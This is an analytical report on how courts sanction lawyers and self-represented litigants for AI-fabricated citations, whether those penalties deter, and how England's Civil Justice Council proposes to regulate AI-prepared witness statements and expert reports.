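Another judge then sent the case, along with a claim against a Qatari bank, to a senior court with a supervisory power to enforce lawyers' duties. The hearing focused on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025). Contempt requires much more than negligence. In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court of Justice found that the barrister had either cited fake cases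 deliberately or untruthfully denied using AI, and that either would justify contempt proceedings. The judges still didn't start them, because she was very junior, another judge had already criticized her publicly, and they were referring her to her regulator, which could also examine how others had supervised her.

In Al-Haroun, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research using AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for legal research. They referred the solicitor to his regulator but didn't pursue contempt, because he hadn't known the cases were false.

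### The main decisions compared

| Case | What the lawyers filed | Power | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mata, 2023 | Six invented decisions, then supposed copies | Rule 11 or inherent power | $5,000 from two lawyers and their firm together; letters to the client and judges |
| Ayinde, 2025 | Five invented cases | Wasted costs; supervisory power | £2,000 each from barrister and law centre; referral to regulators |
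| Al-Haroun, 2025 | 18 nonexistent cases | Supervisory power | Referral to regulator |
| Johnson, 2025 | Five false citations in two motions | Inherent power | Reprimand, removal from the case and bar referral for three lawyers |
| Couvrette, 2025–26 | 15 nonexistent cases, 8 fabricated quotations | Rule 11 and local rules | $15,500 fine, $94,704 in fees, clients' claims dismissed |
| Fletcher, 2026 | 21 errors, including 16 fabricated quotations | Appeals court's authority over its lawyers | $2,500 |
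| Lnu v. Blanche, 2026 | Fabricated authority, then repeated lack of candor | Appeals court's authority over its lawyers | Six-month suspension from that court |

The monetary penalties are hard to explain by the number of fabricated citations alone. Fletcher involved more errors than Mata but drew a smaller penalty. Johnson had the fewest fabricated citations among the American cases and led to some of the most serious professional consequences.

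### Who answers for the filing?

Rule 11 allows sanctions against any lawyer who violated it or is responsible for the violation, and it makes the lawyer's firm jointly liable unless there are exceptional circumstances. LoDuca and Schwartz's firm offered no such circumstances, so it shared their $5,000 penalty. Butler Snow paid no penalty, although one of its partners had caused the problem. Manasco relied on the court's inherent power and looked only at the firm's own conduct, and the firm had warned its lawyers about invented citations since June 2023. Butler Snow might have found it harder to avoid a penalty if the citations had been in an ordinary motion covered by Rule 11.

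*Johnson* is also the most detailed treatment of supervision. Five lawyers' names appeared on one or both motions. William Cranford drafted and filed them. When Reeves added citations, Cranford checked only the grammar and typing, and he explained he didn't normally check what his supervisors added. William Lunsford ran the team and let Cranford use his name. He assumed somebody else verified citations but had never asked anyone to do it.

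Manasco punished Cranford and Lunsford as severely as she punished Reeves, although neither knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT. She released the other two lawyers without sanctions because they had taken no part in writing the motions. One was a junior lawyer whose name was on a motion he hadn't reviewed, and nothing showed that he had allowed anyone to use his signature. The other's name was there by mistake.

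Equal penalties for the three seem harsh on Cranford, who was checking a more senior colleague's work. But he was the last person who could have stopped the motions, and exempting him would imply that a partner's edits need no checking. The case against Lunsford was stronger. As leader, he never made anyone responsible for the citations, so he should have expected some to be false, and his first response to the show-cause order was to ask to miss the hearing.

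Local counsel raise a similar problem. A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court for a single case if a lawyer admitted there joins them. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the California lawyer Stephen Brigandi represented the plaintiffs, with Timothy Murphy as local counsel. Murphy didn't write, sign or file the briefs with the fake cases. He looked briefly at the first one three days after Brigandi filed it and didn't review the others.

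Judge Mark Clarke nevertheless made Murphy pay 15% of the other side's fees, or $14,205.66. In extracts quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), Clarke accepted that local counsel don't ordinarily have to confirm every citation. But the local rule required Murphy to "meaningfully participate" in the case. The court had warned the team about earlier rule violations, and Murphy had serious concerns about Brigandi and the client. He had decided to wait until the briefing was over before withdrawing.

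A local lawyer who receives a brief just before the deadline has a better excuse. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. But in 2025 a Florida judge did sanction local counsel who had no part in drafting a document but filed it without checking its authorities.

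These rulings are compatible if lateness reduces the penalty without removing the duty to check citations. Confirming that 20 cases exist takes well under an hour. Murphy had months, and a lawyer who doesn't have an hour can ask for an extension.

### Candor

Judges give more weight to how lawyers respond when someone questions a citation than to almost anything else. The Fifth Circuit wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, attributed the severity of its June 2026 suspension in Lnu to a "repeated failure of candor", according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide to these orders by the legal data company Vaquill AI. The court also warned that replacing a fake case with a real one isn't an adequate correction unless the lawyer admits that the first was fake.

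Couvrette is an example of an inadequate correction. The defendants identified two fake cases in April 2025. Brigandi filed a notice of errors that didn't address them, and then a reply brief with six more fake cases. When the defendants prepared a motion for sanctions, he filed amended briefs that removed the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. In one place he kept an invented quotation and deleted only the quotation marks. Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

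Professional regulators also punish evasion. In Colorado, the lawyer Zachariah Crabill blamed an intern for fake citations and admitted six days later that he had used ChatGPT. A disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest stayed if he completed probation.

Johnson complicates this pattern because the lawyers were removed from the case even though they confessed on the next business day and apologized. The lawyers in Mata misled the court for weeks and shared a $5,000 penalty. Timing partly explains the difference. Judge Castel called the situation in Mata unprecedented, but by 2025 no lawyer could plausibly claim not to know that chatbots invent cases.

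The two judges also disagreed about what should reduce a penalty. Castel took the embarrassing publicity into account when deciding how much more deterrence the lawyers needed. Manasco refused, because courts don't leave professional discipline to the media. She also gave the lawyers no credit when real cases turned out to support the same legal points, which she called "a stroke of pure luck". That seems right, since the lawyers hadn't known whether such cases existed.

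The judge who removed three Butler Snow lawyers from the case argued mainly that courts wouldn't have so many examples to cite if fines and embarrassment worked. That doesn't establish whether heavier penalties work better. But removal had a benefit besides deterrence. Alabama's attorney general still wanted Lunsford to represent the state, so a fine would have left him in charge of its filings. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that the lawyers also had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case.

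Courts need to penalize lawyers visibly less for being honest about their mistakes. If a prompt confession and a month of evasion lead to the same penalty, a lawyer who discovers a fake citation before anyone else does has a reason to keep quiet. Manasco did allow some leniency, since the lawyers' remorse and the firm's investigation helped them avoid suspension. The Oregon firm benefited much more clearly from admitting its two fake cases.

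### Repetition and harm

Repetition matters because a lawyer who has already received a warning can't claim ignorance. The fakes in *Couvrette* appeared in three briefs over five months. In *Lipe v Albuquerque Public Schools*, a federal case in New Mexico, the plaintiff's side replaced questionable citations with real cases, but one of the replacements included an invented quotation. Four days later, it filed another document that cited nonexistent cases. A second batch of fakes shows that the filer hasn't changed how they work, which is a good reason to move from a warning to a sanction that protects the court.

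The harm to the opponent is easiest to measure in legal fees. Two lawyers owe the Couvrette penalty of about $110,000, and about 86% of it compensates the defendants for their legal costs, though news reports have described it as a fine on one lawyer. The totals in Couvrette and Mata differ so much largely because Avianca hadn't asked for its fees in Mata.

Fees are a fair measure of what the opponent lost, but not of how badly the lawyer behaved. One fake citation in a case with expensive lawyers can lead to a larger fee award than a dozen in a small case. Fees also leave out the harm to the public. When Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition over false AI-generated citations in June 2026, Chief Justice Meagan Flynn said that time spent on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases" (OPB, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*,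 2026).

The English judges listed most of these considerations. A court should look at how the false material got into the filing, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, the cost to other parties and the court, and the effect on the case. It can publicly criticize the lawyer, make a costs order, start contempt proceedings, strike out the case or refer the lawyer to a regulator. The judges thought that criticism alone would rarely be enough and that a referral would usually be appropriate. Referral leaves much of the fact-finding to regulators, who have more time to investigate than a judge with a waiting case. But it causes delay, and the opponent gets nothing from it.

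### Oregon's price list

The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) has tried to make penalties more predictable. In Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, it fined a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law, for a total of $2,000. Clarke used the same rates in Couvrette, where $7,500 for fifteen nonexistent cases and $8,000 for eight fabricated quotations made up the $15,500 fine.

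Setting a fixed amount for each fabrication treats similar filings alike and saves argument about the amount, but it ranks the other cases strangely. The sanction would be $3,000 for the six invented decisions in Mata, before counting any quotations, $2,500 for the five citations in Johnson, and $16,000 for the 16 false quotations in Fletcher. A made-up quotation from a real case costs twice as much as a made-up case, and the sanction does not increase if the filer lies about either.

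The Oregon appeals court has already departed from its schedule of fines. In March 2026 it considered a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, which would have brought a fine of at least $16,500 under the schedule. The court instead fined the lawyer $10,000 (Konnath, 2026, *Ore. Atty Sanctioned $10K For Brief With Fabricated Citations*) because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail, introduced new office procedures, and responded before the court published the schedule.

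Clarke also saw that lawyers who know the price can decide that an occasional $500 is cheaper than doing the research, so he added the defendants' fees to make the total much harder to predict. The list probably works best for setting a starting figure for a careless lawyer who admits the mistake, with additions for evasion and for the opponent's costs.

Even a large penalty may be hard to collect. By June 12, 2026, Brigandi hadn't paid the $15,500, and the court ordered him to explain why it shouldn't hold him in contempt. He asked the court to drop the sanctions, citing his health and saying he had never used AI. His clients have appealed later rulings in the case to the Ninth Circuit.

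### When the client loses the case

Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again. Rule 11 doesn't let a court fine a client who has a lawyer for that lawyer's bad legal arguments, but that limit doesn't apply to dismissal. American courts have long held clients responsible for their lawyers' conduct. In Link v. Wabash Railroad (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an injured man's lawsuit after his lawyer missed a pretrial conference, reasoning that the man had chosen the lawyer freely.

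That reasoning is weak for fabricated citations, since most clients can't tell whether the cases their lawyer cites are real. Couvrette was unusual because Clarke concluded that the lead plaintiff shared the blame. The defendants presented evidence that Joanne Couvrette often represented herself in lawsuits and had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Neither she nor Brigandi offered another explanation, and Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes", according to the ABA Journal.

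The inference is reasonable but open to some doubt, because once the court was asking whether the lawyer or the client had produced the fakes, their interests conflicted, and the client was depending on the lawyer to speak for her. A judge considering dismissal on this basis should first make sure the client has independent advice and a chance to answer separately.

Judges can protect a client who had no part in the fabrication. They can strike the brief and accept a corrected one, as Manasco did. They can appoint or allow a new lawyer, as the Sixth Circuit did in Farris, although that delays the case. In 2025, a Florida federal judge dismissed four related cases without prejudice, so the clients could refile if they still had time, and ordered their lawyer to pay $85,567.75 in fees. A client who permanently loses a claim can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but will generally have to prove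 that it would have succeeded. Dismissal with prejudice therefore makes sense mainly when the client took part in the deception or when nothing else will stop it.

### When both sides use AI

Courts depend heavily on opponents to find fabricated authorities, and an opponent who has made the same mistake is less likely to look. In June 2026, a judge in Aberdeen, Mississippi, removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it, as Amir reported in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (2026).

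Ordering one side to pay the other's fees makes little sense when both have wasted the court's time. Removing the lawyers on both sides avoids that problem and looks even-handed, but both clients must then find and pay new lawyers. It may also punish unequal misconduct equally, for example if one lawyer cited a single fake case and admitted it while the other cited ten and denied it. A judge should still assess each lawyer separately, as Rule 11 requires, and can make each one cover their own client's cost of starting again.

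### Litigants without lawyers

Many of these penalties don't work on self-represented litigants. They have no law license to suspend and no professional regulator, and a fine that a law firm would barely notice could be a month's rent for them. They also have a better excuse, since many have no legal training or access to a subscription legal database.

Judges mostly warn self-represented litigants who cite fabricated authorities. The 50 most recent entries in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, most of them American, include 28 involving self-represented litigants. Sixteen of those ended in a warning, and five show no penalty. The other seven were a $500 fine in California, a fine of 3,000 shekels in an Israeli small claims court, an order to pay costs, a struck filing, a show-cause order, a refusal to consider the argument and a recommendation to dismiss the case. Only four of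 the 22 entries involving lawyers or prosecutors ended in a warning alone. This comparison is rough because it doesn't account for how serious each case was, and the database leaves out fakes that judges ignored or never noticed.

The argument for sanctioning everyone alike is that a fake case takes the opponent as much work to investigate no matter who filed it. That opponent may be a bank or a government, but in a family or neighbor dispute it may be another person without a lawyer, who has to search for cases that don't exist.

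Courts can treat filers equally without imposing equal penalties. A judge applying Rule 11 can consider a person's training, their access to research tools, and what they have learned since their last filing. Someone who was clearly warned that chatbots invent cases, and given the address of a free database, can't reasonably file more invented cases a month later.

A first offense by someone without a lawyer should usually lead to a warning and a chance to file a corrected document. If the person does it again, the court can refuse to read any citation that comes without a copy or a link, and order them to pay an affordable share of the opponent's costs. English courts can require people who persistently bring meritless claims to get permission before filing more, and American judges can impose similar restrictions.

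Dismissal needs particular care because it is the easiest sanction to enforce against someone who has no money, and also the most severe for that person. A lawyer can pay a $5,000 sanction and go on to the next case, but if a judge dismisses a tenant's claim over two fake citations, the tenant may lose a home without anyone deciding whether the landlord was right.

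## Whether the rules and sanctions reduce fabricated citations

Judges who fine lawyers for citing fake cases usually say they want to deter other lawyers. Nobody has shown whether the fines do this, or whether disclosure and certification rules change what people file. Most of the evidence comes from one researcher's list of court decisions, which can't settle either question, though people often quote it as if it could.

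### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the *AI Hallucination Cases* list in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often material invented by AI reached the courts. The list covers decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation alone doesn't count, but Charlotin says he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use.

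Each entry is therefore a written court decision that Charlotin found. One decision can cover a dozen fake cases, and many resulted in a warning. A few don't involve citations. In 2023, for example, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

On October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill downloaded the data two days later and counted 885 American entries involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 as of the download. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a worldwide total of 2,334 by late November.

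Other lists of fabricated citations grew too. An opinion article in National Magazine reports 7 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to mid-April. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports a hundred confirmed or suspected British incidents. The barrister who keeps that list knew of two or three twenty months earlier.

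All of these lists miss cases. The UNC Law Library found that in early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 American decisions, while Lexis had put its warning notice on 889 and Westlaw on 797. State courts hear far more cases than federal courts, but about two-thirds of Charlotin's American entries came from federal courts, probably because federal decisions are easier to find.

### The count has started to fall

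In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that the growing number of fabricated-citation cases suggests Rule 11 isn't deterring lawyers, and quotes a judge who thought earlier penalties had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". In June 2026, Liu and colleagues also wrote that cases had kept rising steadily despite sanctions.

But Charlotin's worldwide count has recently fallen, from 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by November 23. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

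This fall may shrink as late entries are added. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the November total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. So about a quarter of those decisions entered the database after 2025 ended, and the third-quarter figure could still grow. The drop from the first quarter to the second is harder to explain by late entries, but it was only 6%.

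The count also depends on one person keeping up with new cases. In December 2025, when Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day, he said the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". Courts also issue decisions some time after the briefs are filed, nearly four months later in Mata, so some of the third-quarter decisions concern briefs from the spring.

### Why a rise or a fall doesn't settle it

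The number of recorded cases depends on how many people file AI-assisted documents, how often those documents contain a fabrication, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Sanctions are meant to reduce how often the documents contain fabrications. The hypothetical figures below show how the number of recorded cases could rise tenfold even if the rules were working.

| | First year | Third year |
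| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those that a court writes about | 10% | 40% |
| Decisions in the database | 20 | 200 |

In this example, filers were a quarter as likely to cite a fake case as before, but the courts still had more fakes to deal with. A clerk and a researcher could reasonably disagree about whether things had improved.

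AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents also have more reason to look for fakes. For example, an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their false citations. Some courts have begun to fault lawyers whose own filings were accurate, which one lawyer described to the ABA Journal as "somewhat of a slippery slope".

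A fall in the number of reported fabrications is just as ambiguous. Lawyers may be checking citations more, newer models may be inventing fewer of them, or judges may have stopped writing opinions about a problem they now see every month. The number would also fall if lawyers filed fewer invented cases but misdescribed more real ones, which fewer people would notice, and briefs would not be much more reliable.

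Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, though that number would help a great deal in judging whether the rules and sanctions work. The closest attempt to estimate it is a study of complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in four state courts, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. The researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI-assisted writing and estimated how many complaints looked more like those examples than like documents from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, California, the estimated share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. They also found that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Even a perfect estimate for complaints wouldn't show how many briefs people write with AI, and briefs contain most of the case citations.

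*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, makes a cruder estimate. It divides roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so documented incidents, and gets one incident for every 41,000 cases. Clio warns that the true rate is almost certainly higher because some fakes go undetected. The larger problem is that the 40 million includes many lawsuits that end without anyone filing a brief, such as debt claims that nobody answers. These lawsuits provide no evidence of how often AI-written briefs cite fake cases.

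### When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

Rodriguez relies on a standard theory that punishment deters people if it is certain, severe and swift. To see how much certainty matters, suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, and removes the risk. Suppose also that the penalty for a fake is $3,000, the median in Vaquill's count of American lawyer entries that record an amount. If the lawyer cares only about that penalty, checking pays when the chance of being penalized without checking exceeds $600 ÷ $3,000, or 20%.

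The real chance of a penalty is probably much lower, because the draft has to contain a fabrication, somebody has to notice it, and the judge has to impose a payment. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 158, or 27%, record a payment. If 30% of unchecked drafts contain a fake and somebody notices half of those, the chance of a penalty is about 4%. The expected penalty is then around $120 per unchecked brief, so a lawyer who thought only about fines would skip the check.

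Checking a brief can be worth the $600 once costs beyond the median payment are counted. Some payments are much larger than the median because they include the opponent's fees, such as the $23,495.90 that an Oklahoma federal court ordered in Mattox v. Product Innovations Research. About one lawyer entry in five also records a professional sanction. If such a sanction costs the lawyer $50,000 in lost work, it adds nearly $10,000 to the average cost of a ruling. With a 15% chance of a ruling, the expected loss from not checking rises to about $1,600 per brief, well above the cost of the check.

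The 30%, the 50% and the $50,000 are guesses, but the calculation suggests that courts could deter more fabricated citations by improving detection than by raising fines. Doubling every fine would add only about $120 to the expected loss of $1,600, while doubling the chance that somebody notices a fake would add another $1,600. Rodriguez's list of federal rulings also suggests that enforcement is weakest at detection, since 22 of the first 25 lawyers' cases that reached a decision on sanctions ended in a sanction.

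Penalties could also lead lawyers to check only that the cases they cite exist. That check might take half an hour, or $150 of the lawyer's time, which a 5% chance of a $3,000 penalty would justify. A lawyer who stopped there would remove every invented case but leave in real cases that the filing misdescribes.

Fines can't deter a lawyer who never thinks about the risk. Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT for research in Mata v. Avianca, believed it was a kind of search engine, so the size of the fine couldn't have influenced him. Other lawyers have told courts that they were too busy to check. A warning on the filing screen might help lawyers who are unaware of the risk, and an automatic citation check might help those who are short of time. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, suggested to Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Such a fine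 could work through publicity, although lawyers continued to file fabricated citations after Mata was widely publicized.

Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 so that judges acting on their own initiative could sanction unreasonable conduct without finding bad faith, and could award fees. These changes would make penalties more likely or larger. Rodriguez would also remove the 21-day period for withdrawing a filing that contains AI fabrications. That seems riskier, because lawyers would have less reason to correct a brief if doing so no longer avoided a sanction.

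*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted that citations were fabricated. This leniency encourages lawyers to confess, but it also slightly weakens their incentive to check citations before filing.

### The lawyers and litigants in the database

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. The lawyers came from 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%.

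Most American law firms are small, so a random selection of firms would be mostly small too. Small firms could therefore account for most fabricated citations without being more careless than large ones. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted briefs that each group files. Small firms may still have a higher rate of fabricated citations, since a solo lawyer is less likely to have a colleague to check the draft or a subscription to a good database.

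The figures on tools have the same limitation. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool. Half of those involved ChatGPT, and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, the next most common. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About half of those involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often only because more lawyers use it.

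In the two countries with a breakdown, self-represented litigants account for 59% of the American entries and 64% of the British ones. Lee cautions that the British figures don't show who makes more errors.

Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants allows a rough test of deterrence. Judges punish lawyers more heavily, so lawyers' share of the entries should shrink if sanctions are working well. In Pfefferkorn's October 2025 data, lawyers accounted for 42% of the cases (114, compared with 160 involving self-represented litigants). Over the next year, lawyers accounted for 39% of the new entries in the database (about 470, compared with about 725 for self-represented litigants).

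This drop is small and may mean nothing. Lawyers could have become more careful while also using AI much more often, which would leave their share about the same. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that sanctions have had a large effect on lawyers alone.

### Repeat offenders and comparisons between courts

Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's data, four of them in two cases each. Judges criticized the fifth in four cases within 30 days. Repeat appearances alone don't show that sanctions failed, because a lawyer may have filed all the bad briefs before receiving the first order. To test whether sanctions work, a researcher would have to count only the briefs repeat offenders filed after their first order, and compare them with briefs from similar lawyers whom no judge had sanctioned.

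No published study seems to compare fabricated citations before and after a court adopted an AI rule. The closest thing to a compliance study is the Federal Court of Canada's count of AI declarations, which doesn't show whether people checked their citations. Canadian decisions about fake cases rose steeply after that court's rule took effect, but the rise is poor evidence about the rule because National Magazine's figures cover 45 courts and tribunals, and AI use was growing in all of them.

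Researchers could make a better comparison by looking at briefs from a single courthouse where only some judges require a certificate. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so those judges' cases should otherwise resemble their colleagues' cases. The comparison would probably understate the effect of the requirement, since a lawyer who starts checking citations for one judge may do it for all of them.

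Florida's certification rule took effect statewide on June 15, 2026, so a researcher could also compare the change in fabricated citations in Florida briefs with the change over the same months in a state that kept its old rules. A before-and-after comparison within Florida alone could not separate the rule's effect from that of any improvement in the AI models.

### An audit that could answer the question

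Any of these comparisons needs a measure that includes bad citations nobody complained about. A researcher could draw briefs at random from courts with different rules and have every citation checked in the same way. The checkers shouldn't know which court a brief came from, and they should record invented cases separately from false quotations and misdescribed holdings, because a rule might reduce one and not the others. A sample from before 2022 would show how many bad citations lawyers produced without chatbots.

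Researchers have used court files for this kind of work before. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default. In 4% of the cases, they found defects that should have prevented any judgment.

An audit of fabricated citations would need far more than 188 briefs. If 1% of briefs contain a fabricated citation, a sample of that size would include about two of them. If a rule cut that rate to 0.5%, a researcher would need roughly 4,700 briefs from courts with the rule and 4,700 from courts without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same lawyers appear repeatedly.

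At 20 citations per brief, each side would have 94,000 citations, too many to check by hand. A program that wrongly flags 2% of genuine citations would produce about 1,900 false alarms per side, which staff could resolve in a little over 300 hours at ten minutes each. Staff would also have to check a random sample of the citations the program passed, to estimate how many fakes it missed. Checking for misdescribed holdings would take far more reading, so the researcher might use a smaller sample for that.

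The audit should start with briefs that lawyers have already filed. Once a court announces random checks, lawyers have a new reason to be careful, and the researcher would be measuring the effect of the audit along with the effect of the rule.

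## Witness statements and expert reports prepared with AI

Researchers can find invented cases in briefs by checking the citations against a database of real cases, but no such record exists for a witness's memory. If a drafting tool changes a driver's "came out quickly" to "emerged at excessive speed" and nobody keeps the first version, the judge has nothing to compare the new wording with. Asking the driver may not help much, because people who have read and signed a polished account can come to remember the event that way without noticing the change.

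English civil courts are especially exposed to this problem. At trial, a written statement usually replaces the questions that the witness's own lawyer would have asked, so the judge may hear very little from the witness before cross-examination. The rules therefore require the statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable.

Lawyers were rewording witness statements long before chatbots existed, and the rules allow some rewording. In England's business courts, Practice Direction 57AC, a supplement to the court rules, lets a lawyer take the main responsibility for drafting a trial statement. The Civil Justice Council explains that the content must come only from the notes or record of the interview. The Council also found that no generally applicable rule requires lawyers who use automatic transcription to check the result. It warned that statements prepared with AI could mislead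 the court unless lawyers have to keep notes or audio of the interview.

### Why the first draft matters

In Godwin v Godwin (2026), two brothers disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest. One brother and his former wife said in their witness statements that a "digital assistant" had helped with grammar, spelling and presentation. The assistant was ChatGPT. According to the law firm CMS, both witnesses claimed to have written the first drafts themselves, and said ChatGPT hadn't added, removed or rearranged any words. The court didn't have the drafts, so the judge couldn't test this claim or rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase "digital assistant". He approached their evidence cautiously.

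R v FGD, a criminal case from the same year, turned out differently because an early record did survive. The only prosecution witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for court, and their phone contained practice cross-examination questions with suggested answers. English law lets people familiarize witnesses with court procedure but forbids coaching them on their evidence. The Court of Appeal confirmed that this ban covers coaching by AI, as Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* explains.

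The Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's decision to stop the case as an abuse of process, and ordered a trial. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026), the witness had given their main account in a recorded police interview "long before resorting to AI", so the jury would only have to compare the answers in cross-examination with the AI material. The judges also noted that coaching normally happens in private, but here the jury could see all of it. They still warned witnesses not to prepare this way, because in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding the evidence.

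Preparing a witness statement with a chatbot can leave a better record than preparing it in conversation with a solicitor, as long as someone saves the chat. Unlike a signed declaration about AI use, a duty to keep the chat and the first draft would give judges something to check.

### What the Civil Justice Council recommended

The Civil Justice Council published its final report for England and Wales on October 29, 2026. It makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The main one is a new practice direction that would regulate AI based on what it does to a document and the risk this creates.

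Witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw, heard or did, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. A lawyer who prepares and signs a statement would need to make this declaration only when giving evidence as a witness of fact. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) notes that the declaration wouldn't prevent anyone from using a particular tool.

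Experts could use AI to produce substantive content, but they would have to declare it and give enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. The Council gives experts more latitude than witnesses of fact because an expert's opinion should rest on data and reasoning that another expert can check. A second engineer can redo a software-assisted calculation of the load on a beam, but nobody can redo a witness's first recollection of a crash. The Expert Witness Institute says the report also recommends good-practice guidelines on AI for the official guidance to experts, which dates from 2014.

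Lawyers wouldn't have to declare AI use in statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claims) or in written arguments, because their existing duties cover both. In its interim report, the Council also reasoned that AI is becoming so integrated into legal software that a declaration would be hard to make accurately and could lead to more questions and delay. The new practice direction would instead explain lawyers' existing responsibilities and the sanctions for misusing AI. In the consultation, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, supported exempting these documents, while the Law Society, which represents solicitors, leaned towards more transparency.

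The report proposes no rule for self-represented litigants, who were outside the working group's remit. It asks the Council and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, to consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency", according to Legal Futures. Judges disagree about how much of a problem these litigants' AI use is. The Lady Chief Justice told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers easier to digest. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, has suggested a strict page limit to help judges cope with their AI-drafted claims. Both could be right, since a chatbot can make an argument clearer but also much longer.

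### What changed between February and October

The interim report, from February 2026, proposed a declaration only for witness statements prepared for trial. A lawyer would have declared that nobody had used AI to generate the statement's content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Under the final report, the witness would make the declaration, which uses the broader word "influenced".

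| | Interim report, February 2026 | Final report, October 2026 | New South Wales practice note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witnesses of fact | Lawyer declares that AI didn't generate or rephrase a trial statement | Witness declares that AI didn't generate or influence the substance | Statement must say AI didn't generate its content |
| Experts | Explain all but administrative uses and name the tools | Declare AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail to test it | Get the court's permission first |
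| Legal argument | No declaration | No declaration | Author verifies the citations |
| Permission to use AI | A rule allowing applications "may assist" | No requirement to apply | Needed for expert reports and, exceptionally, for exhibits |

Having the witness sign a declaration about AI use makes sense if the witness used the chatbot, because a solicitor may never learn that a witness pasted a draft into ChatGPT at home. But solicitors usually prepare the statements, and a witness may not know what software the firm used. If the solicitor and the witness each declared their own use of AI, the court would learn about both.

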